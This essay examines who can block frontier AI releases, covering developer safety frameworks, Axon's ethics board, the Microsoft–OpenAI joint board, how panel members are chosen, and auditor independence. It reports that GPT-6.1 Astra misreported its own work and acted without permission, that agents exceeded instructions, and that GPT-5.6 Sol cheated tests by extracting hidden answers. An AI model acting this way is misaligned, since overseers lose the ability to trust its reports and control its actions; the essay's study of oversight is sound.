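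### Who can change the threshold

A panel that applies thresholds has little power if management can rewrite them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends whether to adopt them, but leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself checks whether it has met them.

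The Astra model strained this arrangement in the summer of 2026. The April 2025 framework contained no safeguard standard for cyber capabilities at the Critical level. It called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached Critical. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Some Astra training continued in computing environments that met new security requirements, and the company said it would revise the framework.

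OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, and it may well have been right that they were enough. But it went from a provisional finding to a broad launch in under four weeks, although its April 2025 framework had set no standard for that level, and its August announcement did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. An outside panel would want a say over the standard as well as the model, or at least a rule against changing the standard while a model is under review.

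In the same announcement, OpenAI described a procedure for pausing certain training runs and tests. Automated monitors now watch these activities and page the safety, security and research teams when they flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the Safety Advisory Group cannot hold up a launch because it has doubts. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI may have chosen a stricter default for training runs because pausing one for an hour is easier than postponing a product for a quarter.

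### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model to go ahead. They then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. This requirement is a stronger protection than OpenAI's against executives who want to move a threshold, but the board does not vote separately on each launch.

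Requiring two signatures helps if either officer is willing to refuse. It helps less if one of them works for the other. An officer who reports to the chief executive and holds shares in the company can disagree in private, but could lose their job for refusing publicly.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, placed more weight on outside review. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, having outside experts review them with little or nothing redacted. The reviewers' role is advisory. They assess the company's reasoning and make their views public, but they cannot stop a release. Because the trust can now request these reviews and must approve the reviewers, management no longer fully controls who checks its work or when.

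### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring approval from an internal body. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level goes on general release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the case for its safety adequate. The February 2025 version listed three internal bodies as examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework does not set out voting rules or name the executive who could overrule a council.

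Meta and Microsoft leave release decisions to managers. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a leadership team considers the remaining risk and then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. They receive a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the benefits outweigh it. xAI had the least structure. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers and described no committee that must approve a release.

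The table sets out these powers as they stood in the versions just described.

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule | Must it publish reasons? | Publicly known refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee; board; Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive can overrule the advisory group; the board or the committee can overrule the chief executive | Yes for major launches, with redactions; no for refusals | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
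| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general authority over the company | Yes, in risk reports, with redactions | Mythos, withheld from general release in April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Not specified | No duty to publish a council's reasons | Imagen, an image generator that Google withheld in 2022 |
| Meta | Leadership team | Not specified | No duty to publish the team's reasons | Voicebox, a speech generator, in 2023 |
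| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | No duty to publish the officers' reasons | Facial recognition for police body cameras, a refused use and not a refused model |
| xAI | No release body named | Not specified | No duty to explain a release decision | None recorded in the framework |

The refusals in the last column are weak evidence about the bodies in the second column. Google and Meta held back Imagen and Voicebox before either company had a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's executives hold the power to refuse a release, so the decision on Mythos shows that they were willing to forgo a general launch, at least for a time, but not that anyone could have made them do so.

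The rules on publication make refusals hard to study. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning when it makes a major deployment, and California's law requires a report when a large developer deploys a new frontier model. Neither covers a model that the developer cancels. The public therefore learns least about the models that failed review, although these would reveal much more about whether the review works than the models that passed.

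### Axon and the ignored vote

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts who could object to its plans but not block them. Early on, in 2019, the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so. The company could have gone ahead, so the episode shows that good advice can change a decision without formal power, although Axon's commercial interest in the technology may also have been modest at the time.

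In 2022 Axon asked the board about a limited pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. Board members had urged the company to hold back. Three days after the announcement, amid public criticism, Axon said it was pausing the project. Nine board members resigned.

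Eight members had voted against the pilot and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had not voted against it. That member evidently had another objection, most likely to how Axon had treated the board. The school plan was also much broader than the proposal the board had voted on. Even a veto over the police pilot might not have covered it, because Axon could have described the school drones as a new product. After a panel's refusal, a developer could likewise present a frontier model as new by changing its name, safeguards or intended users.

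The resignations did give the members some power. They drew attention to the dispute, and the company had already backed down within days of the announcement. But a member can resign only once, and a mass resignation removes the people who know enough to object next time. The threat of resigning also works best when the public already dislikes the product. Taser drones in schools are easy to picture and oppose. A panel that resigned over, say, inadequate testing of whether a model helps people design pathogens would have a harder time explaining the problem to the public.

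### A test in India without the joint board's approval

Microsoft and OpenAI came closer to making a panel's approval a condition of release. In 2021 they created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed GPT-4 and other advanced models before release. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them. This arrangement had an advantage over a panel inside one firm because each company could question the other's claims.

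In late 2022, however, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that drew on the unreleased GPT-4. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the joint board's approval. Its source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who also said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian trial had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of the model.

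OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by accident. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting and asked whether they knew about it. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found approval for only one. Such incidents added to the distrust behind the directors' brief removal of Altman in 2023.

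The joint board's formal authority hardly mattered here, because Microsoft already had the model and could put it in front of users. The companies might also have disagreed about whether a small trial in one country counted as a deployment. Because developers release models in stages, requiring a panel's approval only for "the launch" invites this argument. It is better to require approval before anyone outside the company can use the model, with exceptions that the panel has agreed to in writing. A technical lock would be stronger still. The system that makes a model available to customers could be built not to start without a code that the panel holds. Microsoft would then have needed to break a security control, which is much harder to do quietly or by mistake than skipping the board's review.

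Kokotajlo's account also points to a problem after the breach. A panel that discovers an unauthorised test has to decide whether to stop a product that is already gaining users. If it does nothing, both companies learn that they can skip its approval without consequences.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent refusal came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that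 might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

News reports differed on how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Zeff wrote that OpenAI would instead focus on making future, more capable models safer, which sounds more like a cancellation.

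It is not clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but she may not have made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it would have fallen to Altman or someone he designated, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Beaumont attributes the decision to the company and doesn't mention any role for the advisory group or the board's committee. The committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it, or only heard about it. The case therefore doesn't show whether the committee used its veto or stayed out of the decision.

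A panel with power only to check whether a model had crossed a capability threshold could have struggled to stop GPT-6.1 Astra for being dishonest. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to speed up AI research, but it has no separate threshold for deception. Deception enters the review indirectly, when a model has dangerous capabilities in one of those areas and the company must show that the model will not misuse them on its own. The Delaware commitments avoid this gap because they let the committee halt a model even if it is within the thresholds.

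The case shows at least that concerns from OpenAI's own researchers could stop a commercially attractive model close to launch, which counts against the view that internal review always gives way to sales. But the timing was unusual. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A launch that went wrong that autumn would have been especially embarrassing. The same executives might decide differently in a calmer year, or if a rival were about to take their customers.

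Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for its "seemingly unilateral decision" but objected that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A binding panel would have made the refusal to release the model less dependent on the mood of OpenAI's executives, but a panel appointed by the industry would still have left the decision in private hands.

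### Why an unused veto is hard to interpret

Supporters of a panel may point to its power to refuse, while critics may object that it has never refused anything. With OpenAI's committee, the public can't tell whether that objection applies. In his November 2025 interview, Kolter said the committee could ask for delays until the company had met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

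Even a complete and public record of approvals would be ambiguous. Suppose a panel has reviewed ten models and refused none. It may be a strict panel, which always refuses an unsafe model, or a compliant one, which never refuses. If the developer submits every model it builds, and each has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a strict panel would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of approving all ten. A compliant panel would certainly approve them all. Under these assumptions, the clean record is about nine times as likely with a compliant panel, so it is good evidence that the panel is weak.

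Now suppose the developer knows that the panel is strict and fixes its models before submitting them, so that only 1% are still unsafe. A strict panel would approve all ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The clean record is then almost equally likely with either kind of panel, so it is very weak evidence of which kind this one is. The veto has worked by making the developer more careful, even though the panel has never refused a model.

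Outsiders could tell these cases apart if they knew how often the developer withdrew a model or added safeguards after the panel's questions and before its vote, how long the reviews lasted, and whether the panel saw every model that reached users. Withdrawals and added safeguards would be common under a strict panel, even one that never voted against a release, and rare under a compliant one. The panel could publish most of this information as yearly totals, without naming unreleased products or describing dangerous capabilities.

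A refusal is easier to interpret, but it can also mislead. A developer might let its panel block a minor product to make the panel look independent, or cancel a model that had disappointed commercially and call it a safety decision. A refusal is most informative when the executives plainly want to launch the model and still obey the panel. None of the three episodes fits that description. Axon's executives wanted the drones and ignored the vote, Microsoft bypassed the joint board, and at OpenAI nobody has said publicly whether the executives had to be persuaded.

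## Choosing and removing the members

A developer can get rid of an awkward panel member by dismissing them, not renewing their appointment, or closing the panel. The rules on removal therefore matter as much as the rules on appointment, which usually get more publicity. The table lists six ways to fill a panel and the removal power that normally comes with each.

| Who appoints | Who can usually remove a member | How free the member is to refuse a launch |
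|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The chief executive | Least free, because the person who wants the launch controls the seat |
| The board of directors | The board | Freer, if the directors do not depend on the chief executive |
| A trust | The trustees | Free of the company, unless it can replace the trustees or rewrite the trust |
| Sitting members | Their colleagues | Free of the company, but dependent on the colleagues' goodwill |
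| Outside bodies, such as universities or scientific academies | The body that made the nomination | Free of the developer, but not of the nominating body |
| A lottery among a pool of experts | Whoever maintains the pool | Free in each case, but a member who refuses too often may drop out of the pool |

A good removal clause can partly make up for a bad method of appointment. If a chief executive appointed members for five years and gave up the right to dismiss them earlier, they would be freer than trustees who need re-election every year. Appointment by the board can also be, in effect, appointment by the chief executive. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who backs an inconvenient panel.

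### Google's council of 2019

Google chose every member of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people who would advise the company on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included an economist who studies privacy, a philosopher, a former deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google planned four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions.

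The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, pulled out within a week, saying that the council was not the "right forum" for the ethical questions at stake, Mobile World Live reported. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for James's removal over her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports that the drone executive's seat revived worries about military uses of AI. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

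Walker had listed the members' credentials but had not explained how Google chose them or what balance it wanted. One could argue that James belonged on the council because a company with customers of all political views should hear from conservatives, or that she did not because the council would discuss technology that might be used against the groups she was accused of disparaging. Google had no published criteria for settling the dispute and nobody outside management to hear the complaint. Dropping James alone would have shown the other members that a campaign could get them removed. Instead, all the members lost their seats, including those nobody had objected to.

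The council could only advise, so closing it caused Google some embarrassment but no other harm. A developer that closed its panel after promising to launch nothing without the panel's approval would have to break that promise or stop launching.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, took about a year and a half to set up its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In 2020 the company chose four co-chairs, including the former Danish prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt, and then worked with them to choose the other 16 founding members. Since then a committee of sitting members has selected candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust have formally appointed them. The company's direct influence shrinks with each round of appointments, although members it approved may look for successors like themselves.

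Members can serve up to three three-year terms. Under the board's charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case. A release panel could copy that clause almost word for word. Facebook put $130 million into the trust in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Because the trust pays the members, no executive can stop their pay after an unwelcome ruling. But Facebook picked the first trustees, and Meta decides whether to top up the fund.

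Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's recommendations on wider policy, but must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In June 2023, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts. Cambodia's government declared the board's members unwelcome in the country, but they remained on the board.

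Meta has generally carried out the binding rulings. By the board's count, Meta had implemented, or reported progress on, about three-quarters of the more than 300 recommendations the board made from 2021 to 2025. That count includes work in progress, so the share Meta has demonstrably completed is lower.

This record is respectable but is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a panel. Restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a flagship model could cost its developer billions of dollars. Meta also kept control of the rules the board applies. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its policy on hateful conduct, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. The members' secure seats did not give them a say in these changes.

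### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

Board members whom nobody has the legal power to remove can still come under pressure to leave, as OpenAI's board shows. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors elected one another. Three directors left that year and the others could not agree on replacements, which left six: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. By Toner's account, Altman tried that autumn to push her off the board because a research paper she co-wrote compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

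On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

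By the night of 21 November, the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024.

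The directors lost because staff and Microsoft could have left them in charge of an empty company. Their only public explanation was one vague sentence, which won them few allies. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, led to the dismissal, so the episode does not directly test what happens when a board blocks a model. A panel that refused one launch would threaten far less than the directors did, since the chief executive would keep his job and staff would keep their shares, but it could still expect pressure from the same people.

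OpenAI's later commitments to two state attorneys general give its safety committee outside support that the 2023 directors lacked. Those commitments may not be permanent. One person interviewed in June told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement before selling shares to the public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wanted people with no stake in its profits to choose most of its directors, so it gave that power to a trust with five seats. Trustees may not own shares in the company. Anthropic's board selected the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it explained that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It wrote in a later announcement that they make these choices "in consultation with Anthropic".

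The trust holds one special share, which pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of its planned public offering. The trustees don't vote on models. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they dislike how the company handles releases, they can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, one of the two officers who approve a launch. That might change the company's habits over a year, but it is far too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

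The trust was also slow to use its power to appoint directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who elected each director as of the start of October. The trust fills four of the seven seats, holders of common stock fill two, and other investors fill one. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could lose a vote they would have won with a full board.

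Outsiders could not be sure that the trust had appointed three of the remaining six. Anthropic had not announced who chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The post infers by elimination that the trust chose him, but the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as the trust's appointee.

Under the structure in the filing, the seven co-founders will also jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything that shareholders decide, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the company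 that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. It does not let the founders pick the directors whom the trust appoints, so the trust could still fill most of the board with people the founders dislike.

The power to amend the trust is a greater threat to it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes rules that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic defended the shareholders' power as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody else could correct them.

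The 2026 filing appears to change who holds this override. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees will receive a class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Giving the override to founders and employees together protects the trust from impatient investors. It protects the trust much less from the founders, because employees may well take the founders' side in a dispute, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

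The trust's detailed terms were still secret four days before the filing, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether anyone may dismiss a trustee mid-term, though one-year terms make dismissal almost unnecessary in practice.

### Outside bodies and lotteries

None of these four companies let an outsider pick the members. A developer could ask a national academy of sciences to name a biologist, a computer security association to name a security expert, and a consumer group to name a third member. Finance has looser versions of this arrangement. A group of public regulators approves the trustees who appoint the members of the international accounting board, and FINRA reserves board seats for public governors from outside the brokerage industry.

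Outside nomination works best if the nominating body cannot recall its nominee before the term ends. Otherwise the member just depends on the nominating body instead of the developer. The nominating body may also have its own dealings with the developer. Universities, for example, buy access to AI models and accept research money from the companies that make them, so a dean who wants to keep a discount has some reason not to nominate a strong critic of the company.

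Drawing panel members by lottery makes it harder to choose them with a particular verdict in mind. The developer, or preferably an outside body, assembles a pool of qualified experts and draws a few at random for each model. The fairness of the draw still depends on who is in the pool. Suppose the pool has 30 experts, 10 of whom tend to side with the developer, and each panel has five members. The chance that a panel has three or more members who tend to side with the developer is about 19%. If the developer assembles the pool and makes sure that 20 of the 30 are such experts, the chance rises to about 81%.

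Random selection can also leave members inexperienced. A member who sits on one panel and then waits two years for the next learns little about how a developer works and may need weeks to understand the tests. One compromise is a small permanent core of members who know the company, with a few others drawn by lot for each model.

### Finding people who can judge a model

A release panel needs someone who can judge whether the tests brought out everything a model can do. It also needs a security expert to say whether a bug the model found would help a real attacker, and a biologist to say whether its laboratory advice would work. A lawyer can tell the panel what the developer has promised. Because the US government now measures cyber capabilities in secret, some of the evidence may be classified, so at least one or two members may need security clearance.

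People who would suffer from a bad release should also be represented, but they are harder to choose. A hospital's head of computer systems knows what an outage does to patients, and a volunteer who maintains widely used free software knows how long it takes to fix a flaw, but neither speaks for the public as a whole. Google's experience suggests that a developer should say which groups it wants to hear from, and why, before it names anyone.

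Anthropic's trust shows how easily a panel can lose technical knowledge. Two of its first five trustees, Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had worked closely on the dangers of advanced AI. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who has endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. But Kingston, writing before the physicist joined, worried that the trust no longer had much expertise on the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

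The board's new safety and risk committee has a similar gap. Its members are Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That membership may be enough for a committee that asks management hard questions and hires specialists, but it would not be enough for a panel that has to decide whether the specialists are right.

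Christiano's career shows how few suitable people there are. He worked at OpenAI before he became an Anthropic trustee, and after his time in government he joined OpenAI's safety committee. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would exclude him and many of the others who know most about the subject. It would be better to bar people with current financial ties from voting but let them give evidence and answer questions. Former employees could vote after a few years away if they had sold their shares. A developer that finds even this too restrictive could pay to train new reviewers, though that would take longer than most launches could be delayed.

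### Terms of office and jobs afterwards

Short terms make members dependent on whoever renews them, while long terms protect bad members as well as good ones. In a field that changes this fast, an expert's knowledge may also be out of date after five years. Meta's three-year terms are a reasonable compromise. Staggering the terms adds some protection. If three of a panel's nine members leave each year, a developer that appoints all the replacements needs two years to change a majority, but it can do so at once if all nine terms end on the same day. KSL reports that Anthropic plans to stagger its own directors' terms after most of its founders have left.

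A single, non-renewable term would free members from worrying about reappointment, but they might then think about their next job, and the developer under review is often the best-paying employer in the field. In August 2026 the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He may never have softened a judgement in the hope of a job, and his experience as a trustee may make him a better executive. But a trustee who expects such an offer has a reason to please the company, and the public cannot tell whether that expectation influenced the trustee's decisions.

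In the United States, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A release panel could similarly bar members, for one or two years after they leave, from working for any developer they had reviewed. Members should leave the panel as soon as they start negotiating for such a job, rather than when they sign the contract. The ban will put off some good candidates, especially younger researchers who expect to spend their careers in industry, so it should be short, and the developer should announce it before anyone accepts a seat.

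Members can also have existing ties to the developer. Christopher Stubbs, the physicist who joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026, had until that month been an adviser on AI at Harvard. In that role he helped secure the faculty's access to models including Anthropic's Claude, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The connection is mild, since buying a company's product does not make someone its ally, but a developer should disclose such ties itself rather than leave the public to learn of them from the press.

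### What to ask when a developer names its panel

A press release about a new panel usually describes the members' careers. These facts are more useful:

1. Who chose each member, and by what criteria? Google gave no criteria in 2019 and could not defend its choices when people attacked them.
2. Who can remove a member, and for what? Meta's trustees can act only on misconduct, never on a member's decisions.
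3. Who can close the panel or rewrite its powers, and how large a majority do they need? The founders and employees of Anthropic can apparently overrule its trust together, and Google's management ended its council with a short note.
4. When do the terms end, and does the company have a say in who comes next? Anthropic's trustees consult it about new members, and their own terms last only a year.
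5. What shares, contracts or recent jobs connect the members, or their employers, to the developer? Stubbs had helped to arrange Harvard's access to Claude.
6. How soon may a member take a job with the company? Cuéllar moved from the trust to an executive post.
7. How long may a seat stay empty, and who breaks a tie? One vacancy at Anthropic gave the chief executive a casting vote, and OpenAI's board had shrunk to six by the time it dismissed Altman.
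8. Which members could find a mistake in the developer's own tests? Anthropic's trust lost its two specialists in AI risk within a year of its launch.
9. Who outside the company will support the panel if staff and investors turn against it? OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but within five days three of the four who had voted to do so were off the board.

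## Keeping the panel independent of the developers who pay for it

A panel whose members nobody can dismiss may still depend on the developer for money for salaries, a copy of the model to test and permission to publish what it finds. If reviewing models is its business, it also needs another contract next year. A developer can withhold any of these without dismissing anybody or giving an order.

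### Money, access, publication and future work

Suppose a review organisation gets half its budget from one developer, and its director knows how many salaries that money covers. When a test gives an alarming result, the director asks for a second run to be sure, but a reassuring result goes straight into the report. Each decision looks like ordinary scientific care, but because only the alarming results are rechecked, more of them are left out of the report.

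Reviewers who take no money still depend on the developer for access, which has a similar effect. A developer can provide a model six weeks before launch or six days before, with or without its safeguards, and it has little reason to be generous to a reviewer who embarrassed it last time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early statement by the evaluator METR, says that whether METR did this kind of work itself would depend partly on whether frontier companies were keen to work with it and would give it the access it needed.

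If the developer must approve the reviewers' text, the reviewers may leave out sentences they expect its lawyers to strike. Readers never learn of these omissions, because the developer did not have to strike the sentences.

The prospect of future work influences both organisations and individuals. An organisation known for lenient reviews attracts other clients, and an individual may hope for a job at the developer, as the last section described. This dependence is the hardest to see from outside, because at the time of the review the developer has not yet paid for or promised any future work.

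Removing one kind of dependence on the developer does not remove the others. A charity funded by donations may still need the developer to give it access to the model, and a well-paid panel with full access may be unable to publish its findings.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make paid reviewers honest comes from factories in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water.

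The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half, 233 plants, entered a new system with four parts:

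1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

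The other 240 plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

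The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them at random than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This finding also counts against a view that Duflo and colleagues take from earlier psychological work, that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial.

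Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

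The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because they were introduced together. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The old system already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, made audit teams renew their certificates every two years and threatened to disqualify cheats. These rules didn't keep the audits honest while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

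### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and a flat fee from a common pool would work in much the same way for AI. A developer could not replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one, and the reviewer would earn the same whatever the verdict. But only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, whereas 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year. If only three reviewers are in the draw and one is lenient, a developer would still get the lenient one a third of the time. Each reviewer must also be able to protect every developer's secrets.

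Spot checks would have to be more frequent for model reviews than for plant audits. If each job has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies reports on ten plants has an 89% chance of being checked at least once. A reviewer who handles two frontier models a year has only a 36% chance of being checked in that year. A panel with few cases should therefore have a second team repeat part of every review.

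Even then, the second team may not settle who was right. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but results for an AI model depend on how testers prompt it and count odd behaviour. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours they take a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270, and leaving them out gave 71. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Two reviewers could therefore have reported 11 hours and 71 hours without either being biased.

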